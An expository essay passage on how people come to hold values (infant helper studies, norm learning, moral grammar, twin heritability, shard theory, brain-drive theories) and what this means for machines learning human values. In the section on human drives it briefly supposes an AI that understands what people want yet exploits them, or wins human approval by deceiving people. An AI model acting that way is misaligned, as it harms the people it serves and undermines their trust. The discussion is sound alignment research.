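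The calculation uses the averages and variances but not their causes, so the result would be the same whether the people of B were patient because of their genes, their schools or their long winters. The cause matters only when conditions change. If the winters made people patient, the machine should predict that their grandchildren in a warmer country will be less patient, whereas habits taught in families might persist after the move.

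## What infants and children bring to moral learning

Surveys of adults can't settle whether the widespread approval of cooperation is innate, because other people have been teaching those adults values for decades. Babies have had far less time to learn, so if they already treat kind and unkind acts differently, an innate explanation becomes more plausible. It still isn't certain, because a six-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand hours and has spent many of them with adults who come when she cries and fetch what she can't reach. Nor does the late appearance of a trait prove that it is learned, since some unlearned traits, such as beards, also appear late.

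### Helpers and hinderers

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported the best-known experiment on this question in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies watched a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. Sometimes a second shape pushed the climber up from below, and sometimes a third shape pushed it down from above. When the babies had lost interest, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer and noted which one they reached for. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. When the object on the hill was lifeless, the babies showed no preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down. Another version added a neutral character. At each age, 7 of 8 babies preferred the helper to the neutral character, and 7 of 8 preferred the neutral character to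 the hinderer.

In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that babies may just like bouncing. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. When Scarf's group made it bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in the new version didn't stay fixed on the hilltop, so the babies may not have realised that it wanted to get there.

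ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, then repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the result in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, 567 of whom gave usable data. The babies watched the hill show on film and reached for one of the characters. Only 49% chose the helper. Among babies who saw the version with a lifeless object, 56% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

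Researchers on both sides took part in the study, and they still disagree about what it means. Markus Paulus presented the result as a challenge to innate morality in an LMU Munich news release, *Study Challenges the Idea of Innate Morality*. Hamlin puts more weight on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, acknowledge several failed replications, including this one, but argue that the overall preference for helpers is robust even counting the failures. A recent meta-analysis, *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, combines 181 results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months and estimates that 64% prefer the kinder character.

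The true figure for the filmed hill show is unlikely to be 64%. If about half of the 567 babies saw the version with a climber, the standard error would be about three percentage points, which puts 49% five standard errors below 64%. The meta-analysis also found smaller effects in larger studies. That pattern often appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although the meta-analysts tested for publication bias and found none. They did find that results differed between live shows and films. But film can't be the whole explanation, because Woo and colleagues showed filmed puppets to eleven-month-olds over Zoom, and the babies looked longer at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away.

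To limit what babies could already have learned, Geraci, Surian and colleagues tested newborns about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Sicily (*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, 2025). The newborns saw two films side by side, both with faceless grey balls. In one, a ball tried twice to climb a slope and another ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping film, and on average they watched it for 46 seconds, compared with 30 for the hindering film. In a control experiment, where the ball on the slope never moved by itself, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The researchers repeated the helping experiment with 18 more newborns, and 14 again looked longer at the helping film, but they couldn't repeat the control because they lost access to newborns.

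Hamlin, who also worked on this study, said in UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts* that it could be "telling us something really important about human nature". Five-day-olds have surely never watched anybody help a ball up a slope, so it is hard to see how they could have learned the preference. It is less clear what they prefer. Both balls in the helping film head uphill, and Geraci and colleagues accept that newborns may like agents that act in line with each other, without any sense that one act is better than another. Looking longer at something is also weaker evidence of approval than reaching for it.

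If the babies do prefer helpers, they must be inferring what the climber wants. The climber slides down the hill as often as it goes up, so an observer who assumed it wanted whatever it did would see nothing helpful in a push to the top. To see the push as help, a baby has to treat the climb as the goal and the slide as a failure. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone can't supply this division between wants and mistakes. The babies in the hill show could use the climber's gaze and repeated attempts as clues, but they still had to take these as signs of trying.

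Real people do not always act consistently. In two further experiments by Woo and colleagues, eleven-month-olds watched puppets that usually helped or usually hindered, but that acted out of character in one of five performances. The results were mixed when the uncharacteristic act came last, and the infants showed no preference when it came first.

### When children start to follow local rules

Toddlers in very different places like to help. *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* describes young children in a rural small-scale society who helped both when someone asked and when nobody did. According to the editorial *Early Moral Cognition and Behavior*, Robert Hepach and Esther Herrmann found that the pupils of children aged three to nine responded similarly to scenes of helping in Germany and Zambia. But adults may encourage helping everywhere. *Early social-cognitive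 development as a dynamic developmental system* reviews evidence that caregivers' encouragement and praise early in a child's second year are related to how much the child helps, both then and later.

Differences between societies appear when being generous requires children to give something up. Bailey House and colleagues (2013) studied 326 children, aged three to fourteen, from six societies. Children became more generous with age at about the same rate everywhere when generosity required no sacrifice. When it did, children in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood. After that the groups diverged, and each moved towards the behaviour of adults in its own society.

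In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2020), House and colleagues tested whether children come to share like the adults around them because they become more responsive to social norms. The study covered eight societies, from city dwellers in Berlin to Hadza foragers in Tanzania. Adults' choices in a sharing game followed what other members of their society said was right. The researchers also told some children that the generous choice was right and others that the selfish choice was. Older children responded more to this than younger ones. In all eight societies, the change came in middle childhood, around the time the children's own sharing began to resemble that of local adults.

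Children probably learn how much to share from the people around them, and they can learn it quickly. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) reports that children shifted their behaviour towards the norms of an unfamiliar setting after brief exposure to it.

The common timetable could mean that an innate capacity for learning norms matures in middle childhood. Many researchers hold a similar view, as Cecilia Heyes explains in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. They leave open whether any particular norms are innate but say that natural selection has shaped the mechanisms by which people acquire them. Heyes herself is sceptical. Children could also start following the rules at about the same age everywhere because that is when adults start insisting on them. Barbara Rogoff and colleagues found in 1975, from ethnographies of 50 societies, that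 adults commonly start giving children real responsibilities between the ages of five and seven.

### The case for a moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser think children start with much more than a willingness to follow norms. Borrowing Chomsky's argument about language, they propose that everyone has an innate moral grammar, a set of unconscious rules for analysing actions. On Mikhail's account, the mind first works out what someone did, what they were aiming at, and which effects were means to that aim or side effects they only foresaw. It then applies principles to the result, including one that forbids harming people on purpose and another that permits harm as a side effect if the good is large enough and there was no better way to achieve it.

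Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues (2007) tested the distinction between means and side effects on about 5,000 visitors to a website. They used two versions of the trolley case with the looping track. In both, diverting the trolley saves five people and kills one man. In the first, the man is heavy and his body stops the trolley, so saving the five depends on his being there. In the second, a heavy object stops the trolley, and the man happens to be standing in front of the object. Diverting the trolley was acceptable to 56% of people in the first version and 72% in the second. Most of those who judged pairs of such cases differently couldn't give an adequate reason.

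Mikhail and Hauser argue that parents can't teach in words a principle they can't state. Parents instead tell children things like "don't hit your sister", which doesn't mention means or side effects. Yet three- and four-year-olds already use intentions to tell apart acts with the same result. The evidence children receive therefore seems too limited to explain the distinctions they draw, and Mikhail and Hauser conclude that the distinctions must be innate.

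People's inability to state a rule is weak evidence that the rule is innate. Few English speakers can explain when to use "the" rather than "a", but they must all have learned it, because many languages have no such words. The claim that children get too little evidence to learn such rules is a more serious argument for innateness, but assessing it requires calculating how much evidence a good learner would need.

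### Learning a rule from a few examples

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues made such a calculation for a related distinction, between doing something and allowing it. Most people think they mustn't drop litter but don't think they have to pick up everybody else's. Adults rarely explain this to children, so how do children learn that the rule only forbids dropping litter?

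Nichols and colleagues' answer is the size principle, which Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum had used to explain word learning. Suppose a child hears an unfamiliar word three times, each time for a different Dalmatian. The word could mean "dog", but then it would be a strange coincidence that all three dogs were Dalmatians, so it probably means "Dalmatian".

The same reasoning applies to rules. Imagine a nursery where a teacher sometimes tells children off about toys on a shelf. The rule might be "don't put toys on the shelf", which a child could break in, say, 8 ways. It might instead be "don't let toys stay on the shelf". That rule covers the same 8 cases and 16 more, in which a child walks past a toy that somebody else put there. If the teacher's examples are a random sample of the things the rule forbids, any particular example has a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/24 under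 the broad one. In general, if the narrow rule covers n cases, the broad one covers N, and k independent examples fit both, then the examples multiply the odds in favour of the narrow rule by

(N/n)^k

In the nursery N/n is 3, so each example triples the odds in favour of the narrow rule. Three examples multiply them by 27 and five by 243. Even if a child starts out thinking the broad rule is ten times as likely, after three examples the narrow rule is ahead by 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%. After five it is ahead by about 24 to 1. But if the teacher ever scolds a child for walking past someone else's toy, that rules out the narrow rule, because it doesn't cover that case.

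Nichols and colleagues found that in transcripts of adults talking to young children, nearly all the rules were about what the child did rather than what the child allowed. They also taught adults made-up rules by showing them examples of violations. People who saw only examples of somebody doing the forbidden thing judged that allowing it was fine, while those who also saw examples of somebody allowing it took the rule to cover both.

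One example convinced most of the adults that a rule forbade only doing something, not allowing it, although by the size principle a single example should shift the odds only modestly. They must have already expected rules to be of that kind, and a nativist could say that this expectation is innate. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols replied in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) that people may have learned it from other rules they know. They taught some participants three rules against allowing something and then introduced a new rule. Those participants were more likely than others to think that the new rule also forbade allowing. Since a few minutes of experience can shift the expectation, it could well have come from experience, though an innate expectation might be just as easy to shift.

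Scott Partington, Nichols and Tamar Kushnir also tested children in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023). They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight examples of people from one of two unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule, and asked whether the rule applied to the other group too. Adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds used the statistics of the examples to decide. The five- and six-year-olds mostly assumed that the rule applied to everyone, whatever the examples were. This counts against the idea that children are born expecting norms to apply only to their own group. It also suggests that the youngest children, whose learning the model most needs to explain, don't always reason as it predicts.

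The calculation depends heavily on how the teacher picks examples. Suppose she scolds children only for what she sees them do, because she doesn't notice a child who ignores a toy on a shelf. Then each of the 8 acts has a probability of 1/8 whichever rule is in force, so the odds never change and the child can't learn anything about allowing, even from a thousand scoldings. A child who took the examples for a random sample would become certain of the narrow rule without good reason. People may plausibly come to care more about doing than allowing in this way, but then they would have learned the distinction from what adults notice rather than from what adults value.

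The size principle is also not a full answer to Mikhail. It shows that a learner can choose between two rules from little evidence, and a child could choose between "don't harm people as a means" and "don't harm people at all" in the same way. But she can only choose a rule she is able to consider, and to consider rules about means and side effects, she must already analyse actions in the way Mikhail says is innate.

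### Learning how much other people count

A good deal of moral judgement consists of weighing one person's interests against another's, with no clear rule to apply. Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum propose a model of how children learn to do this in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017). In simplified form, the model says that person i values an outcome according to

U_i = R_i + Σ α_ij R_j, summing over every other person j

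R_i is how good the outcome is for the person choosing, i, and R_j is how good it is for person j. The weight α_ij is how much i cares about j. It is 0 if j is a stranger whose interests i ignores, and 1 if i values the stranger's interests as highly as her own. The learner watches people make choices, assumes that those choices roughly follow the Boltzmann formula, and infers the weights from them.

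Suppose a girl watches her aunt choose between saving one relative and saving two strangers. Survival is worth 1 to each person, and the aunt gives the relative a weight of 3 and each stranger a weight of 1. Saving the relative therefore scores 3 and saving the strangers scores 2, so she will usually save the relative. If she does, the girl gets only a little evidence from this one choice that her aunt gives the relative a high weight.

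The niece learns faster by treating her aunt as a member of a group. The model assumes that people in a group have weights that vary around a shared average, and it infers both the average and the amount of variation from the people it has already seen. Together these serve as its prior for anyone new, much as each country's average and variance did in the patience example. The amount of variation matters a great deal. Say five of the girl's relatives give family members weights of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, which have a variance of 0.02, and a sixth relative's behaviour suggests a weight of 5, with an error variance of 1. She should put this down mostly to chance and estimate 3.04. If the first five weights had been 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with the same average but a variance of 2, she should estimate about 4.3. (Both figures treat the variance as exactly known, which is generous with only five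 relatives.)

In the nursery example, the learner started with expectations about rules that had to come from somewhere. Here, it learns its expectations about people from the people themselves. A child could begin with only a vague idea of how much weight families give each member and form a fairly definite one after observing a few relatives. At least for this part of morality, this answers the argument that shared priors must be innate.

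Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also model how the learner forms her own values. She moves her weights towards those of people she cares about, and she tries to make her principles fit her feelings. For example, a boy from a family that distrusts foreigners might make a foreign friend and resolve the conflict by caring more about foreigners in general. In simulations, values pass from one generation to the next and sometimes change substantially within a few generations. These simulations show that such a learner could acquire a morality, but they don't show that children learn this way.

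### What the models take for granted

Both models are much less nativist than a moral grammar, but neither starts from nothing. The size principle favours the narrowest rule that fits. After three different violations in the nursery, that rule forbids only those three acts, and the size principle favours it over "don't put toys on the shelf" by (8/3)³, or about 19 to 1. The size principle therefore can't explain why a sensible child never considers this rule, or considers it very unlikely.

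A learner that prefers short rules would reject a list of particular acts, since the list takes longer to state than "don't put toys on the shelf". But a rule's length depends on the vocabulary used to state it, and this one is short only for a learner that already has the idea of putting something somewhere. A rule about side effects needs the ideas of intending and foreseeing. Nichols's argument is compatible with children having some of these concepts from birth. Children might also pick up the concepts while learning to talk, and a language model could get them from text.

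The model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assumes that the learner already knows what is good for each person, and this knowledge is harder to supply. This causes no trouble in their examples, which concern life and death, because nearly everyone is better off alive. Ben's nightly cake is a harder case. A learner could find out how much Ben's friend cares about him by watching her, if it already knew whether he is better off with the cake. If it wrongly assumed that he is, it would mistake a friend who hides the cake for an enemy. The model therefore explains how a child might learn whose welfare matters, and how much, but not how she learns what that welfare consists of.

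Infants seem to understand parts of this idea. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) presents evidence that they take help as a sign that one character cares about another, much as the model infers a weight from a choice. They may not yet connect help with how much it benefits the recipient. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, twelve-month-olds watched one character clear an obstacle from another's path. The researchers predicted that the infants would then expect the helper to remove whichever obstacle saved the other character the most effort, but the infants showed no such expectation. Three-year-olds, however, could tell which of two characters had made someone's task easier and so had really helped.

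## How genes could shape values, and whether a machine must copy them

Researchers study infants to find what all children have in common, and twins to measure how much of the difference between people's values comes from differences in their genes. People can easily mistake findings from twin studies for evidence of what all children share, and part of the debate about how people acquire values has depended on that mistake.

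### What twins can show

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary from person to person. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. So if identical twins agree about politics more than fraternal twins do, their greater genetic similarity is a likely reason.

Researchers divide the variance in a trait into three parts. Heritability, written h², is the share that comes from genetic differences. The shared environment, c², covers whatever else makes children from the same home alike, such as their parents' opinions. The remainder includes experiences that only one twin had and careless answers to the questionnaire. The correlations between twins should then be

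identical twins: r = h² + c²

fraternal twins: r = h²/2 + c²

Suppose scores for conservatism have a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. The difference, 0.2, is half the heritability, so heritability is 40%. The shared environment accounts for 20% of the variation, and everything else accounts for the remaining 40%.

This calculation assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics. If they do, the heritability estimate is too high. It also assumes that couples pair up at random, whereas conservatives tend to marry conservatives, so their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. If the true share were 60%, the same two correlations would give a heritability of 50% and a shared-environment contribution of only 10%.

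John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing found nearly this pattern among American twins in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005). Genetic differences accounted for 43% of the variance in conservatism and the shared environment for 22%. After they allowed for the similarity of couples, the figures were 53% and 11%. For party identification, genes accounted for only 14% and the shared environment for 41%. It seems that genes affect people's general outlook, but that people mostly learn at home which party to support.

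Religiousness also becomes more heritable with age. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Heritability was 12% for childhood religiousness and 44% for adult religiousness, while the contribution of the shared environment fell from 56% to 18%. For political ideology, Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2014) combined data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and found genetic influence on nearly every measure. But when they searched people's genomes, they found no individual variant with a reliable effect, as we would expect if thousands of variants each made a tiny difference.

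Adoption studies can check these results without relying on twins, because adoptive parents raise children who did not inherit their genes. Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children had reached their thirties. They found that parents influenced most of the measured political attitudes through both genes and upbringing. The genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the effects of upbringing were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

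Twin studies may still overestimate heritability. Scott Alexander's *Missing Heritability* (2025) quotes the geneticist Sasha Gusev on teacher-reported attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which the heritability estimate was 69% from twins but 5% from a method that looks for the genes themselves. Gusev says other behavioural traits show similar gaps. The second method misses many rare variants, so its figures are probably too low. But some of the gap may also come from error in the twin studies, in which case the true heritability of political attitudes could be well below 40%.

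Even a perfectly accurate estimate of heritability would describe only differences between people. Almost everyone is born with two legs because of their genes, but the number of legs a person has is hardly heritable, because most people with fewer have lost one through an accident or illness. Heritability is a share of variance, so it can't measure what people have in common, and twin data can't test for a universal human nature. A trait can also be heritable without having genes of its own. For example, playing basketball is probably heritable, largely because height is.

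Twin studies also usually compare people within one country, so they miss anything that affects everyone in that country equally. If a new school curriculum made every citizen two points more patient, the differences between citizens would stay the same, and so would heritability.

### Shard theory

Genes start building a brain before it has learned anything, but many of the things people care about are concepts they learn later. Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes therefore can't make people fear death by wiring up a detector for thoughts about death. The concept probably forms in different neurons in different people, and the genome can't specify in advance which ones.

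Turner compares this to the problem of an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will presumably learn what trees are. But the engineer can't know before training where in the network that knowledge will end up, so he can't write code that checks whether the AI is thinking about trees. Similarly, genes can specify a response only to signals that arrive by a predictable route, such as sugar on the tongue or a face-like pattern on the retina.

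Turner argues against the idea that genes could find the concept of a person because it always forms in roughly the same place relative to the brain's visual areas. People who are blind from birth also care about others, but Turner says their brains develop a very different organisation, so a detector placed for sighted people would miss the concept in them.

He has changed his mind several times about how strong this argument is. He first put the chance that evolution had found a way round the problem at less than 4%, then revised it to 8%, to 3% and, in October 2024, to 30%. He made the last change because of gradient routing, a new technique for training a neural network so that what it learns about a chosen subject ends up in a chosen part of it. If engineers can control where a network learns something, perhaps genes can do the same in a brain.

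*The shard theory of human values* (2022), by Turner and Quintin Pope, develops the argument into a theory of how people acquire values. They assume that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random, that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them. Suppose a baby happens to get some juice in her mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, which makes her more likely to reach for the carton next time. As she learns more about the world, the reward also strengthens plans such as crawling to the kitchen and, eventually, asking for juice. Turner and Pope call the result a shard, a set of mental habits built up by past rewards and activated by certain situations. Adults have many shards, including ones for friends and honesty, and they often conflict.

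On this theory, people want the things that led to reward in the past, not reward itself. That would explain why hardly anyone wants electrodes implanted in the pleasure centres of their brain, even though the electrodes would be extremely rewarding.

Learning by reward may be only part of how people acquire values, though. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) argues that the theory fits conditioning well but neglects top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. Someone convinced by an argument for vegetarianism, for example, can give up meat at home, at work and on holiday all at once, without a separate reward in each place.

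### Miller's objection

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory is close to the old view of the mind as a blank slate. He cites a review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. He also lists evidence that genes influence tastes in food and partners, moral intuitions, religiousness and political values, and he puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. Heritability also often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood. Miller thinks heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else.

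In the discussion under the essay, Pope said he expected genes to explain about half of the variance in values. Shard theory is about how they do so. If one child's brain responds more strongly than another's to company or novelty, the two children will seek different experiences and end up with different values. Pope pointed to the domestication of foxes, which would have been impossible if all foxes had been born with identical reward systems. Turner made a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is very unlikely to have built circuits for algebra.

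Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer, explained in the same discussion why heritability might rise with age. He imagined a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing. If nobody mentions such ideas during her sheltered childhood, she won't hold them. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across the ideas that suit her. Koenig's results for religion fit this account.

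Heritability therefore can't decide between Miller and shard theory, since both predict it. One commenter agreed with Miller that human values are largely genetic but told him that the statistic couldn't support his conclusions. Another, tailcalled, pointed out that Miller had also misread the shared environment. Miller counted culture as part of it and inferred from its small effects that upbringing and culture matter less than people think. But a culture that all the twins share, like the new school curriculum, can change everyone's values without showing up in the figures.

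Miller also argues, without relying on heritability, that genes can build a spine or heart without having to locate the finished organ. Gene variants spread if they happen to produce a better spine, and he sees no reason why variants that produce a fear of death shouldn't spread the same way. He considers Turner's argument a failure of imagination, because biologists have found thousands of adaptations for avoiding danger without knowing how genes produce them.

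The comparison with the spine misses part of the problem, because a spine doesn't have to connect to something whose position depends on what the animal learns. Turner accepts that evolution selects for people who avoid dying, but doubts that it can do this by attaching fear directly to the abstract idea of death. He also points out that biologists would rarely notice adaptations that evolution had failed to produce.

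Some of shard theory's defenders argue instead from the size of the genome. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth at most two bits, or about 750 megabytes in total. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so genes can't set each one separately. This is correct, but a short program can produce a large and orderly structure, as the genome does when it builds a heart from billions of cells. Genes could therefore still specify a good deal of innate structure in the brain, and we can't tell from the size of the genome what that structure is about.

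Miller and his critics may be describing different parts of the same process. Miller mentions Tooby and Cosmides's point that genes can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Nearly every baby gets food, warmth and comfort from other people. If simple rewards are enough to turn that experience into caring about people, then caring would be universal and depend on genes, even though each child would have to learn it.

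### How an instinct could find a learned concept

Byrnes's theory is more detailed than shard theory, which borrowed heavily from him. He divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no content and learns throughout life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and steers what the first part learns to want. He objects to calling these drives crude. He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

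In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) tries to explain how innate drives could respond to learned concepts. Suppose a woman hears from one friend that another finds her attractive. She blushes, even though her cortex represents this fact as activity among neurons that have no innate labels.

Byrnes starts with an easier case, fear of spiders. The brainstem has a rough innate detector for small skittering things, and when it goes off, the person feels jittery. Circuits in areas such as the amygdala learn to predict this reaction from whatever the person is thinking at the time. After a few encounters, thinking of a spider or hearing the word is enough to cause the jitters. Genes don't have to specify where the concept of a spider will form, because the learning circuits find it. The reaction could still attach to the wrong thought if the person was daydreaming about Taylor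 Swift when the spider appeared. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider before learning occurs.

Social instincts could work in a similar way. Innate detectors for faces and voices would train a signal that is active roughly when a person is thinking of someone else. Byrnes proposes that this signal makes the brain briefly ignore its own body's feelings. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably its estimate of what the other person feels, so the brainstem can respond to it as such. Seeing a friend in pain would be unpleasant, while seeing an enemy in pain would be pleasant. The same circuit would produce a wish to be liked, because it is most active when the other person makes eye contact and so is probably thinking about the observer.

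In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the output of this circuit into four kinds of reward, which he calls sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. He thinks approval explains much of why people follow norms. A commenter on the sequel, *Social drives 2*, objected that approval might keep people enforcing a norm but couldn't have made them start. Sympathy might explain the first punishments for harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes. Byrnes agreed that this was a good challenge and suggested that such social patterns first arise from non-social causes.

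He calls the division into two parts "rock-solid in my mind" but describes the particular social circuits as speculative and oversimplified. He can only guess where in the brain the signal for thinking of another person would be, and suggests that researchers look for it by tracing the outputs of the brainstem's face detector. The paper's latest version, a May 2026 preprint, still has "a sketch" in its title.

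Several commenters on Turner's post had proposed related solutions. One argued that systems for regulating hunger and other bodily states evolved long before large learning brains, so genes could specify goals in terms of those states and leave the brain to learn which objects affect them. Another compared the problem to imprinting, in which a duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, nearly always its mother. This rule is much simpler than the concept of a mother, and, as expected from such a rule, a duckling that sees a person first will follow the person.

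If Byrnes is right, people understand one another partly because they are alike, as Tooby and Cosmides claimed, but they are alike mostly in their drives and feelings, and each person has to learn the concepts.

### Knowing about human drives and having them

A designer could use a theory of human drives to give a machine a prior about people, so that it expects them to avoid pain and care for their children before it has observed any of them. The designer could also use the theory to give the machine similar drives of its own. A prior would help the machine learn people's values but would not make it care about them, since it is possible to understand very well what people want and still exploit them, as confidence tricksters do.

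People who can't feel pain show how far someone can understand a drive without having it. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied 12 people born unable to feel pain. They judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, but tended to underestimate it in films of injuries where the victim showed no reaction. So a learner without a drive can recognise it when others express it, but may do worse when they don't. However, these patients had all the other human drives to help them, and a machine would have none.

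Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay propose a prior in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016). They rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that he believed all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. Sarma and Hay suggest that human values are roughly these mammalian motives combined with human intelligence and thousands of years of cultural history. A machine that began with the seven motives would have fewer possible explanations of a person's behaviour to search through. If a man reads to his daughter every night, it would treat care for her as a likelier motive than enjoyment of turning pages.

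Such a prior would also supply some of the normative assumptions that behaviour can't, such as what people want and what they want to avoid. If the prior is wrong about that, no amount of observation will correct it. The science behind this prior is also in dispute. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, for example, denies that each basic emotion has its own circuit in the brain. In a later paper with Adam Safron, Sarma and Hay themselves called for systematic replication of the key findings before anyone builds on them.

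Seven motives also leave nearly everything about a particular person undetermined. Miller suggests that a machine could use information about relatives to improve its estimates. Suppose the average score for patience is 7 and a woman's identical twin scores 10. If the correlation between identical twins is 0.6, the machine should estimate 8.8 for her. If the twin is fraternal and the correlation is 0.4, it should estimate 8.2. As with the national averages, the machine can do this without information about what causes the resemblance. Miller also expects machines to predict values from people's DNA, although a commenter thought that a few megabytes of someone's social media posts might reveal more.

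Roger Dearnaley goes further in the forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. He would use evolutionary psychology to define human values, as an alternative to Yudkowsky's proposal that machines should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Commenters objected that evolved motives include tribalism, which few people would want a powerful machine to serve, and that evolved values conflict with one another.

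Evolutionary psychology offers a way to tell wants from mistakes, because an evolved motive can fail to do what it evolved to do. The human taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce, so Ben's nightly slice of cake might count as a mistake. But by the same standard, couples who use contraception are making a mistake, and most of them would disagree. If every evolved motive counts as a value instead, whatever its effects, then Ben's sweet tooth and his concern for his health are both values, and the definition can't settle which should win. Tribalism raises the same difficulty. Evolutionary psychology can predict that people will favour their own group, but someone who regrets doing so is appealing to another of their values, and the theory gives no reason to overrule their regret.

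Byrnes is interested in the second purpose, giving drives to the machine. He thinks somebody may one day build an AI that learns much as the brain does, and he wants it to care about people for their own sake. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he proposes that researchers work out how human social instincts operate so that engineers can copy them, though not necessarily all of them. On his account, people with little sympathy or approval reward tend to become sociopaths, while spite comes from the same circuit as compassion. An engineer would therefore want to strengthen some of the circuit's outputs and remove others, but nobody knows whether those outputs can be separated cleanly.

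The desire for approval is also a risky drive to rely on. People can win approval by deceiving others, and they seek it only from those whose opinion matters to them. One commenter said that humans don't care whether birds approve of their choices. A machine far more capable than people might come to care just as little about human approval. In the comments on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, Byrnes said he hadn't meant to suggest that giving AI this drive was "definitely a great plan".

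Pope is more optimistic. He argues that people acquire values through a simpler process than alignment researchers had assumed, since simple rewards can produce very complex values. If he is right, an engineer could concentrate on choosing suitable rewards and experiences, without having to write down human values or even copy human instincts closely. Turner sees encouraging evidence in how reliably people come to care about real things such as dogs and family, although their genes could specify only rough signals.

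But every person who has acquired values in this way had a human reward system and grew up among other people, so those cases can't show how much the reward system could change before the resulting values stopped resembling human ones. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many highly specific training signals, and that AI researchers have explored such signals far less than network designs and learning rules. Pope's optimism would still be justified if a few of those signals accounted for most of how people acquire values. But if caring about other people depends on dozens of them acting at the right ages, an engineer who left some out might find out only from how the finished machine behaved.

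## Experiments in inferring rewards from imperfect people

Researchers who build machines to infer what people want usually build in an assumption about how people's wants lead to actions, and rarely anything like a human drive. The machine then infers the wants from behaviour. Most of the experiments take place in small mazes, which are very unlike human life. But when researchers simulate the person in the maze, they know the true rewards and can check whether the machine inferred them correctly.

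### Reading a goal from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked whether people infer goals in roughly the way that IRL does. An observer who knows how a sensible agent would pursue each possible goal can use that knowledge in reverse, to get from the agent's route to its goal. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning, and they state it with Bayes' rule:

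P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The first factor on the right comes from a planner that uses the Boltzmann formula. The second factor is the observer's prior about goals.

Sixteen people watched films of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The experimenters told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each film stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the dot walked round a solid wall in its way, people gave A and B similar ratings. When the wall had a gap and the dot still walked round it, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Bayes' rule can produce a similar answer. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, and a dot heading for A goes round the wall 60% of the time while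 a dot heading for B does so 30% of the time, then seeing the dot go round makes A twice as likely as B.

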